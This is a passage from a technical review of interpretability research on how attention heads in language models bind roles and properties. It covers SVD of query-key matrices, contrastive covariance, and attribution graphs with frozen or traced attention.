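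This rule can make a score look simpler than it is. If the terms are 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four cancel, so the rule counts only the first, although the 2 also raises the score. Still, the counts fit what the heads do. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, since it has to compare tokens in every respect. Removing the selected components from an earlier head's output usually weakened the model's preference for the correct name, while barely changing the residual stream.

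### When singular vectors match features

A few large terms would be easy to explain if each singular vector matched a feature. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* proves that this happens under certain conditions. Suppose a head learns to attend only when feature a is present at the query position and feature b at the key position. After ideal training, QᵀK has a single term, with directions

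u ∝ A⁻¹a and v ∝ B⁻¹b

Here A is the sum of ddᵀ over the directions d of all features that can occur at the query position, and B is the same sum for the key position. If the feature directions are spread evenly, A and B only rescale vectors, so u and v point exactly along a and b.

Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away from the feature directions. Let a be (1, 0), and let the only other feature at the query position point along (1, 1). The formula then gives a singular vector u along (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from a. It still detects a well, because it is perpendicular to the other feature.

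The study also proves that slight unevenness tilts the singular vectors only slightly away from the features. The proof requires a measure of unevenness below ½, but SAE features in GPT-2 small scored between 10 and 55, so the guarantee doesn't cover that model. In a toy model with similar unevenness, though, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

The toy model learned its features and a single attention head together. In one run, it had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to match 20 pairs of them. All 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. The features in these pairs also became perpendicular to the others, which reduced interference.

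Every pair in that run had a different target score. This matters because two equally important pairs have equal singular values, and any joint rotation of the two pairs of vectors is then an equally valid decomposition, so the singular vectors could be mixtures of the features.

A head can also have more feature pairs to match than dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, the least important pairs shared the last singular vectors, so the head could match a feature from one pair with a partner from another. In a head that tracks several relations at once, this would be a binding error.

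Researchers don't know the true features of a real model, so the study tested an indirect prediction that a few terms should account for attention. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reconstruct how far the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. This number fell during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the sparsity, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it. The largest contributions often came from terms with small singular values, so researchers can't find the important directions just by taking those with the largest singular values.

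### One role, two signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tried to describe what the directions respond to. For a given prompt, they traced which earlier parts of the model caused a head's attention by writing along the head's singular vectors. A language model described each of these signals from text where the signal was strong, and a judge model then checked whether the description fitted such text better than random text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

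In GPT-2 small, a head that copies the recipient's name received very different signals depending on whether that name came first or second in the prompt. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked the name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

The descriptions are only suggestive, since a language model wrote them, but they agree with Makelov and colleagues' finding that such a head uses the order of the names. The signal changes between the two kinds of prompt even though the role stays the same, so the head doesn't seem to use a general mark for "recipient".

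Singular vectors can also select words that are merely compatible. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang et al., 2026) describes these vectors as gates that let information pass between matching words. In Llama 3.2-1B, male names changed the representation of "he" more than that of "she". If a sentence mentions two men, this match doesn't determine which one "he" refers to.

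### Contrastive covariance

SVD gives directions without labels. Lee and colleagues start with a label instead. They choose a property, such as an item's category, and collect keys that match the query in this property and keys that don't. If q = Qx is a query and k = Ky is a key, they calculate

ΔC = (average of qkᵀ over matching pairs) − (average of qkᵀ over non-matching pairs)

They call this the contrastive covariance, although they don't subtract the means of q and k as an ordinary covariance would.

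Suppose a head's queries and keys have two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for foods and −1 for tools, and the second is 1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones. To isolate category, we pair each query with one key from the same category and one from the other, making both keys singular or both plural. The top left entry of qkᵀ is then 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched pairs. The bottom right entry has the same average in both groups, say 0.5, so it cancels in ΔC. If category and number are unrelated, the other entries cancel too, and ΔC has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

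An SVD of ΔC then gives the query and key directions for the property, which here are both (1, 0). *PRISM-Δ* (2026), a method for making language models attend to highlighted parts of a prompt, uses the same kind of difference. A standard theorem shows that the first k singular vectors span the k-dimensional subspace that captures as much of the difference as possible.

The diagonal entries of qkᵀ add up to the score q·k, so the diagonal of ΔC adds up to the average gain in score from a match. In the example, the average score rises from −0.5 to 1.5, a gain of 2. But the SVD ranks directions by their share of the whole matrix, including off-diagonal entries, which don't affect this average. So a large singular value doesn't guarantee a large effect on attention, and the directions need a causal test.

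### A retrieval task with a known answer

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on attention heads they trained on an artificial task. Each of 16 items had one of ten labels and two hidden codes, which were lists of random signs. A selector vector contained the codes of one item, written in different directions. The head had to attend to that item and return its label.

Lee and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a code used by counting the singular values that made up 99% of the squared size of ΔC. This gave the correct number for both codes when the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. In one 16-dimensional head, the first code had three signs and therefore eight possible values. The queries and keys formed clusters at the eight corners of a cube when projected onto the recovered directions.

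The causal test exchanged only the components of two items' keys that lie in the recovered subspaces. Exchanging both codes moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Doing the same in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

The method failed when the codes needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then stored them in superposition, so parts of one code in the query also interacted with parts of the other code in the key. The estimated numbers of dimensions no longer matched the true ones. Lee and colleagues don't know how often this happens in real models.

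Even when the head has enough room, the features a researcher defines may differ from the ones the head uses. In a version of the task with continuous codes, the head treated each coordinate of a code as a separate feature, while the method returned the whole code as one subspace.

### Categories and boxes

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, starting with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They used a task from *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), which had already found that a few singular components of these heads had a strong causal effect in Llama-70B.

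For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each ΔC had only one dimension. Swapping the keys' components in the five-dimensional subspace moved attention from items in the requested category to items in another, and did so much more effectively than swapping their components in a random subspace. Some attention didn't move, so these heads must also use other features. The five directions may represent more than category, because fruits and vehicles differ in many other ways that researchers can't hold fixed in real text.

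The binding experiments used prompts such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z", with nine objects, followed by a question about which box holds the jam. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had found three ways in which models answer such questions:

- By position: the jam is the second object, so the model picks the second box.
- By identity: the model picks the box whose vector contains information about jam.
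- By a direct pointer: an earlier step has already found the answer, and the model follows a pointer to it.

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, with 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Models compensated with the other two mechanisms.

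Lee and colleagues looked for the subspaces behind position and identity in nine heads that often attended to the correct box.

| Property | Matching key | Non-matching key | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | the box with the same position as the jam | boxes in other positions | 2 or 3 |
| Identity | the jam's box | the corresponding box in a copy of the prompt with "pen" instead of "jam" | 9 or 10 |

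The position comparison doesn't fully isolate position. Lee and colleagues always asked about the same object, jam, so the matching box differed from the others in its contents as well as its position. One of the two or three directions could therefore be specific to jam. In their causal tests, they asked about objects they hadn't asked about when calculating ΔC, which reduces this worry.

Exchanging the components of the correct box and another box in either subspace alone moved some of the attention, and exchanging them in both subspaces moved most of it. The same exchange in random subspaces had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the heads use these directions to find the right box.

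To measure what the subspaces leave out, Lee and colleagues split each query into a position part, an identity part and a remainder, whose contributions add up exactly to the score. In the one example they published, identity contributed more than position, and part of the score remained unexplained. The position part also favoured one wrong box, and the identity part another. They gave no average for the unexplained share, so it is unclear how completely the two properties explain these heads.

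The remainder could include properties that nobody has thought to test. Contrastive covariance can find a property only if researchers can name it and construct matching and non-matching pairs, so the method is better for testing a hypothesis about a head than for discovering what the head does.

### From boxes to agents

For boxes, these subspaces capture a simple kind of binding. "The jam is in box Z and the hat is in box O" has the same words as "the hat is in box Z and the jam is in box O". When the model is asked about the jam, a head that uses position or identity will attend to Z in the first case and O in the second. Swapping the keys' components in these subspaces reverses which box the head attends to. This resembles a role edit, but Lee and colleagues measured the head's attention, not the model's answer.

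The tests with new objects also support the method, because a subspace that had memorised which object goes with which position would not have helped with them. As with Munigety's new names, though, this is not quite the unseen-pairing test. Lee and colleagues mention using new objects only for position, so the identity subspace might work less well for them.

Agents and patients are a harder case because the same person, such as a doctor or a nurse, can fill either role. In these prompts, an object and a box never change places, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise drew the fillers of each role from separate sets, such as names and foods. If a head numbers whole clauses, both people in "the doctor treated the nurse" have the same number, so the number links them to the same event but doesn't distinguish who treated whom. If it numbers the people, the numbers give only their order, and a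 passive sentence reverses which role comes first.

Word order causes another problem. In "The doctor treated the nurse", the answer to "Who treated the nurse?" comes before "nurse", so the vector at "doctor" can't yet contain information about the nurse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models need the direct pointer in such cases, but Lee and colleagues didn't look for its subspace.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* comes closer to studying roles because each person in its prompts has two relations, such as Jose being born in Austin and living in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, shifting the relation index encoded in the activations shifted the model's prediction towards the answer for the other relation. However, the entity and relation indices both follow the order in which people and relations first appear. The experiments also changed the residual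 stream rather than a particular head's queries and keys. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) links similar order information to the queries of heads in later layers, but doesn't show that the heads distinguish agents from patients.

Lee and colleagues did not try a role swap between people, but their method would suit one well. Researchers could write active and passive sentences in which every person is sometimes the agent and sometimes the patient, then ask either who gave the treatment or who received it. Repeating both names after the event, in varying order, would let the model mark each person's role. The matching key would be the person in the queried role, and the non-matching key would be the other person.

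For the unseen-pairing test, researchers would calculate ΔC from sentences where the lawyer appears only in the patient role. They would then swap the lawyer's and the doctor's components in new sentences where the lawyer is the agent. If the subspace represents roles, the head's attention and the model's answer should both switch to the doctor, in both active and passive sentences. If the swap works only in active sentences, the subspace probably represents word order.

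## Attribution-graph edges when attention is frozen

Query-key methods explain why a single head attends to one token rather than another. An attribution graph covers more of the model, tracing how active latents affect one another on one prompt, from the input tokens to the next word. To make these effects easy to calculate, researchers usually freeze attention, treating the attention weights from that prompt as constants. The graph can then show that the answer "doctor" came from the word "doctor" in the prompt, but not why the model attended to that word instead of "nurse".

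### Replacing the MLPs

In an ordinary MLP, as the section on bilinear layers showed, a feature's effect depends on the other active features. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE. Its only nonlinear step is the one that sets each latent's activation. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced a way of tracing circuits with transcoders. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

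In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. For a prompt containing an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover a single layer. The cross-layer version merged latents that had formed a seven-step chain in the single-layer version, where "Copenhagen" latents only activated other "Copenhagen" latents. However, the model may actually take some of the steps that the shorter graph leaves out.

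The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the team left out those where the model was more than 80% confident.

The "local replacement model" for a single prompt also adds back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as a constant error, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their observed values. It has exactly the same activations as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

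### The weight of an edge

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active latents at each position, the errors and the likely next words. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the weight

A(s → t) = zₛ · (eₜ · J dₛ)

Here zₛ is the source's activation, dₛ is its direction and eₜ is the target's encoder row. The matrix J maps a vector at the source's layer and position to the target's layer and position through the frozen model. With a cross-layer transcoder, the formula sums one such term for each layer the source writes to.

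J is a sum over all the routes between the two latents. A route that stays in the residual stream at one position leaves the vector unchanged, apart from the frozen normalisation. A route through an attention head multiplies the vector by OV and by the attention weight. If the source is at position j and the target at position i, a route through one head contributes

zₛ · aᵢⱼ · (eₜ · OV dₛ)

The last bracket depends only on the weights of the model and the transcoder, while the activation zₛ and the attention weight aᵢⱼ depend on the prompt. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same separation to find which earlier tokens activated a latent, and through which head.

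A latent's incoming edges, plus a constant, add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Effects over several steps are not linear, because an intermediate latent may switch on or off.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the fixed part of an edge stays the same across inputs, so a connection that is important on one prompt will often matter on others. But with millions of latents, many large weights connect unrelated latents, which makes the fixed part hard to interpret without a prompt. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got more interpretable lists by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together.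 This measure greatly changed which connections ranked highest, so a summary over many prompts partly reflects co-occurrence.

### Pruning, errors and interventions

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to one. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, then N + N² + N³ + … gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

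Pruning lowers a graph's completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while the default graph, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. In another example, a cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a single-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37.

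An error node has no incoming edges, so the graph cannot be used to trace what influenced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Error nodes could hide information about roles in the same way.

Because the replacement model might work differently from the original, the graphs were also tested by intervention. One test switched off latents one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents in the original model. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. Another test made the same changes to the activations of both models. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences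 grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable for identifying which latents matter and the direction of their effects, but less reliable for the size of effects many layers away.

These experiments also kept attention frozen in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a direct edge is then almost certain to pass, so the real test is whether the effect continues to the next latent as predicted. Interventions with attention frozen can't detect a latent's influence on where the model attends.

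### Exchanging the doctor and the nurse

Consider the prompt "The doctor treated the nurse. The one who gave the treatment was the". Suppose that one head at the last token finds the answer by giving the agent an attention weight of 0.9 and the patient 0.1. The "doctor" latent has an activation of 1, and the fixed weight from it, through the head, to a latent that promotes the answer "doctor" is 2. Now exchange the two people in the first sentence:

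| | The doctor treated the nurse. | The nurse treated the doctor. |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "doctor" | 1 | 1 |
| Attention to "doctor" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fixed weight | 2 | 2 |
| Edge to the answer "doctor" | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If the numbers for "nurse" mirror these, the edge from "nurse" to the answer "nurse" rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The graphs differ, and in each one the strongest edge comes from the right person, so the method passes the role-swap test. It would also pass with passive sentences, as long as the model answers correctly.

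But the difference comes entirely from the attention weights, which the researchers copied from the model. The head might have attended to a token marked as the agent, or to the first noun, or it might have learned separately that doctors treat people. All three would produce the same graph for the first prompt. Comparing graphs of active and passive sentences could rule out a simple preference for the first noun, but so could reading the attention weights directly.

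In a passive sentence, the words that determine the answer may be missing from the graph. Suppose that "was" and "by" affect the answer only by changing the query at the last token, so that the head attends to the second noun. They then have no path to the answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect something similar happens when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" had very little influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects attention.

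The unseen-pairing test is uninformative for the same reason. If a lawyer treats a teacher and the model attends to the lawyer, the graph will have a strong edge from "lawyer" whether or not anyone has examined that pairing before. The graph records a solution the model has already reached. A role edit can act only on the attention weights. Researchers could replace one prompt's weights with those from the role-swapped prompt and recalculate the edges. If the answer switched, that would show that the binding affects the answer through attention, but not how the model computed the binding.

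### The limit in the authors' own examples

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the crux, and report many other cases where attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

The simplest example is a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but the interesting part is that an attention head attends to "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this basic relation between two tokens in small models by studying QK scores.

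Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent active on tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they are crucial. The paper only speculates about how these latents direct attention. One possibility is that the model gives "B" and "1945" a shared identifier, like the matching identifiers on Wattenberg and Viégas's list. A graph with frozen attention also doesn't explain the query-key directions that Lee and colleagues used to link objects with boxes.

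### Binding at a single position

Graphs are more informative when the model has already combined the relevant facts at one token. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents at the equals sign that resemble conjunctive features, representing a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They receive edges from latents for the two final digits and strengthen latents for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the combined latents weakened too, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph traces how the model combined the two digits, but addition gives the same result in either order, so the example doesn't involve a relation where order matters, such as who did what to whom.

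Their analysis of addition also applies to passive sentences. Suppose a latent should be active whenever the doctor is the agent, and its input is a sum of contributions for "doctor first", "doctor second", "active verb" and "passive verb". The doctor is the agent when mentioned first with an active verb or second with a passive verb. These two cases together use each contribution once, and so do the two cases in which the doctor is the patient, so both pairs have the same total input. If the input exceeds the latent's threshold in both agent cases, it must therefore also exceed it in at least one patient case.

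So the model can't identify the agent in one step of this kind. It might first form a latent such as "doctor second in a passive sentence", which would appear in the graph as a node with its own incoming edges. Or it might attend differently in active and passive sentences, in which case the graph contains only the resulting constants. Two models could therefore give the same answers even though the binding is visible in only one of their attribution graphs.

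*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports both kinds of circuit in a task about coloured shapes. Models trained only on text find the position of the requested colour at one token and the position of its shape at another, then match the two positions without ever combining the colour and shape information. In models also trained on images, a head copies the colour into the shape's vector, creating an explicit bundle. The study used probes and attention blocking rather than attribution graphs. A graph should trace the bundle much better than the position matching, but it would not explain why the head copied that colour to that shape.

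Ge and colleagues found a mixture of the two in GPT-2 small. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a latent at "Mary" represents both the name and the fact that it follows "and", and the graph can trace this latent to the two words. An attention head at the end of the prompt then uses the latent to find "Mary". Ge and colleagues explained this step separately by splitting the attention score into pairs of latents. When they changed the opening names to "Mary and John", the model relied on different latents, including one for an entity likely to be the main topic. As in Franco and colleagues' study, the cues change with word order, even though Mary is the recipient in both prompts.

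### Frozen attention in 2026

Freezing attention is still common practice. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes it as part of analysing a prompt with cross-layer transcoders, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention as constant.

Freezing attention probably does little harm in the main experiment of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). They gave five Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, planning latents for "accountant" strengthened latents that promote "an". Both were active at the last token, so this part of the circuit didn't depend on attention. Switching off the planning latents made a correct "an" less likely. In prompts where a model had failed, multiplying the planning latents' activations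 by five made "an" more likely. Both effects were much weaker when all other latents were held fixed, which supports the graph's intermediate step from the planning latents to the latents that promote "an".

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built graphs for Gemma-3-4B that connect parts of an image to words. They tested their circuits by changing latents and transplanting parts of one circuit into another. However, they ran these tests on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results by inspection, so the evidence about the original model is weaker.

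Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1, which generates images from text. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The graph showed latents on the words "stop sign" strengthening a latent for red, while latents for the requested colour weakened it. To test whether the graph was useful, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red latent together with three others, chosen in different ways:

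| Choice of the three latents | Requested colour appeared | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Active together with the red latent | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Taken from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour was not statistically significant, but the latents from the graph did less damage to the object, so the edges seem to contain some information that co-occurrence lacks. The experiment measured whether the requested colour appeared, but it did not test binding. A role-swap test would do this by comparing "a blue strawberry on a white plate" with "a white strawberry on a blue plate" and checking which object receives which colour.

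Merging positions in these graphs would make that comparison harder. A typical graph for an image latent has about 10,000 nodes, so Mazur and colleagues combine all the copies of a latent at different positions and add up their edges. They record where each latent was active, but the merged edges no longer distinguish a "white" latent's effect on the strawberry from its effect on the plate. They also state that their graphs show where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

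Researchers accept this limit mainly because freezing attention makes direct effects exact and fairly quick to calculate. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the edges into a target. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Training the transcoders can take far more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 processor-hours for a cross-layer transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

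If attention could vary, an edge would also have to include changes in the softmax, and every attention score would depend on pairs of latents instead of single ones. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe how to add such pairs to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

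## Adding the causes of attention to attribution graphs

Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns, which the graphs otherwise treat as fixed. For each edge between two tokens, they calculate how much of the effect each attention head carried. They then split that head's attention score into pairs of latents, as in the section on query-key pairs, to see why it attended where it did. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this method identified latents that, when changed, redirect a head's attention and often change the model's answer too. Two of their examples involve a simple kind of binding, while the others only require the model to match properties of words.

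### One head per step

In a transcoder graph, an edge can cross many layers, and the information may pass through several heads on the way. For example, information about "doctor" might move to "treated" through one head and then to the last token through another. With 12 heads per layer, a route has 13 options at each layer, because it can use any one head or skip the layer. Across five layers, that makes 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, without counting the different tokens a route could pass through. Calculating each head's share of an edge quickly becomes impractical as the edge crosses more layers.

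Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of making every edge pass through at most one head:

- training multi-token transcoders, whose latents move from one token to another
- training SAEs on the output of each attention layer and adding their latents to the graph
- training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only latents in adjacent layers

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders in more detail. Each latent has an encoder at the token where information starts and a decoder at the token where it arrives. The latent moves information between tokens using a weighted sum of the heads' attention patterns, with its own fixed weight for each head. They trained transcoders with 100,000 latents on single layers of an 18-layer model. Transcoders that limited each latent to one head usually needed two to four times as many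 active latents for the same accuracy, which suggests that models spread one kind of attention over several heads. But the latents take their attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to explain attention patterns directly by letting each query latent interact with only one key latent. About a thousand latents accounted for nearly all of what this method explained. These latents handled induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word or a similar one. The team could not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active latents.

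Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream because, with the other two methods, errors build up across layers until error nodes dominate the graph. But with these SAEs, each step passes through an ordinary MLP instead of a transcoder. Effects through an MLP aren't linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt in question.

Each edge is then the sum of three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. For a source latent s at position j and a target latent t at position i, a single head contributes

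zₛ · zₜ · aᵢⱼ · (dₜ · OV dₛ)

This number is the head loading. Unlike the previous section's formula for a route through one head, it includes the target's activation zₜ. It also uses the target's decoder direction dₜ instead of the encoder row, because here the SAE's encoder is used only to calculate activations.

For example, suppose the source is "doctor", with an activation of 1, and the target is a latent for the answer "doctor", with an activation of 2. One head has an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 1, so its loading is 1 × 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Another head has an attention weight of 0.5 and a bracket of 0.2, so its loading is 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The first head accounts for 90% of the attention part of the edge, so its score is the one to explain.

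### Copying a name

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt from the previous section, head loadings showed that the edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer ran through a small set of heads. The attention scores of these heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific match between query latents and key latents for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They weakened the aunt-or-uncle latents at "Sally", but only where these heads calculate their attention scores. Haiku then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The heads could still copy all the information at "Sally", so the change must have come from where they attended. The team suspects they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention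 of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

In an earlier step, some heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" and copy to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". They attend there because a query latent for first names matches a key latent for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

Linking a title to a name is a simple form of binding. A role-swap test could compare "Aunt Robin and Uncle Alex" with "Aunt Alex and Uncle Robin", with "Aunt" appearing again later in each prompt. The latents that Kamath and colleagues removed would probably not be enough to identify the right name, since they cover both aunts and uncles. The model could use the latents for "the previous token was 'Aunt'", but the published prompts mention only one relative, so they don't test this.

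An attention score can also have several causes. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later continues with "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". One contributing pair of latents is "Mary" in the query and "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and the other is the aunt-or-uncle latents on both sides. The two pairs contribute to the score separately, with little interaction across them.

### Selecting the right option

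The previous section's question about the end of the Second World War has a similar explanation. A query latent that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question matches a key latent for "correct answer". The constant part of the query also matches this key latent, so the heads seem to favour correct answers even in other contexts. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" latent on option B's tokens and strengthening it on those of A or C. The model's answers changed, which they regard as confirmation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies the same method to 129 multiple-choice questions and reports that some pairs of latents lower the correct option's score.

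This task requires binding, because the model has to connect each letter with the content of its option. If 1945 were option A, the "correct answer" mark should move with the date, and the model should answer "A". Kamath and colleagues hypothesised that the model binds the letter to the option by copying "B" to "1945". A head could then use the mark to select the option and read the letter from the same place.

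There is some evidence against this explanation in other models. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models with the options placed before the question, so the models couldn't mark the correct option while reading it. Yet in three combinations of model and question type where accuracy was above 90% in either order, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. The author concludes that these models must mainly use some other mechanism, but acknowledges that the same heads could be part of different circuits.

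Later work on Haiku makes this second possibility more plausible. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduced a tool for examining what a head does across a large collection of text. It studied one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where the head was most active. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including in sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. Different latents are active in each case. Their directions are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. So a head could keep its function while the mark it responds to changes with the order of the question and the options.

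A head like this could also retrieve the agent of a sentence if something had marked the agent as relevant. However, Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples in detail. Their best guess is that the head has a single function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

### Matching properties

Haiku completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand". A small group of attention heads turns information about "small" into information about "large", and latents for "opposite" on the query side help determine where these heads attend. When Kamath and colleagues weakened these latents, the model began to output "petit" or words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Weakening latents for adjectives on the key side had a smaller effect.

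They also asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the question mentions red. One might expect it to recall the colour of a banana and compare this with the colour in the question, but the team found no clear evidence of that. Instead, separate groups of heads detect agreement and disagreement:

| Query latent | Key latent | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
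|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | banana | higher | lower |
| red | banana | lower | higher |

Both groups of heads attend from the colour to "banana", but they write different information, which leads to "Yes" or "No". The latents at "banana" that fed into the answer did not make this difference clear. It became visible only when head loadings showed that different heads carried the edges.

The team weakened one "yellow" latent and added one "red" latent on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Increasing the output of one head of either kind could also reverse the answer, though changing "No" to "Yes" took a larger increase. The same heads helped to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, a latent for numbers five apart, active at "23", matched the "5". Again, the team found no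 clear sign that the model had worked out the answer first.

These heads compare a word with what the model has learned about bananas or numbers, but binding depends on how the sentence relates its words. "The strawberry next to the banana is red" and "the banana next to the strawberry is red" contain the same words, but only the first gives a fruit its usual colour. A head that only checks for agreement with "red" could attend to the strawberry in both.

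Luger and colleagues found a similar comparison of known properties in another head and tested it on more examples. They wrote 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. In the residual stream, a country's vector is slightly similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for foreign cities.

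On ordinary text, this head was harder to understand. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Splitting the score into pairs revealed a latent for Zambia at "a", which an earlier head had put there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The list of pairs can therefore reveal causes that are not apparent from the words alone.

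### Competing tokens and hidden causes

A list of pairs explains one score, but not how the softmax weighs that score against the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the lists for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but they have to look for the important negative effects by hand. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. For instance, it might attend to a word marked as the agent, or to the grammatical subject if no word is marked that way. Examining one pair of tokens at a time would miss such a rule.

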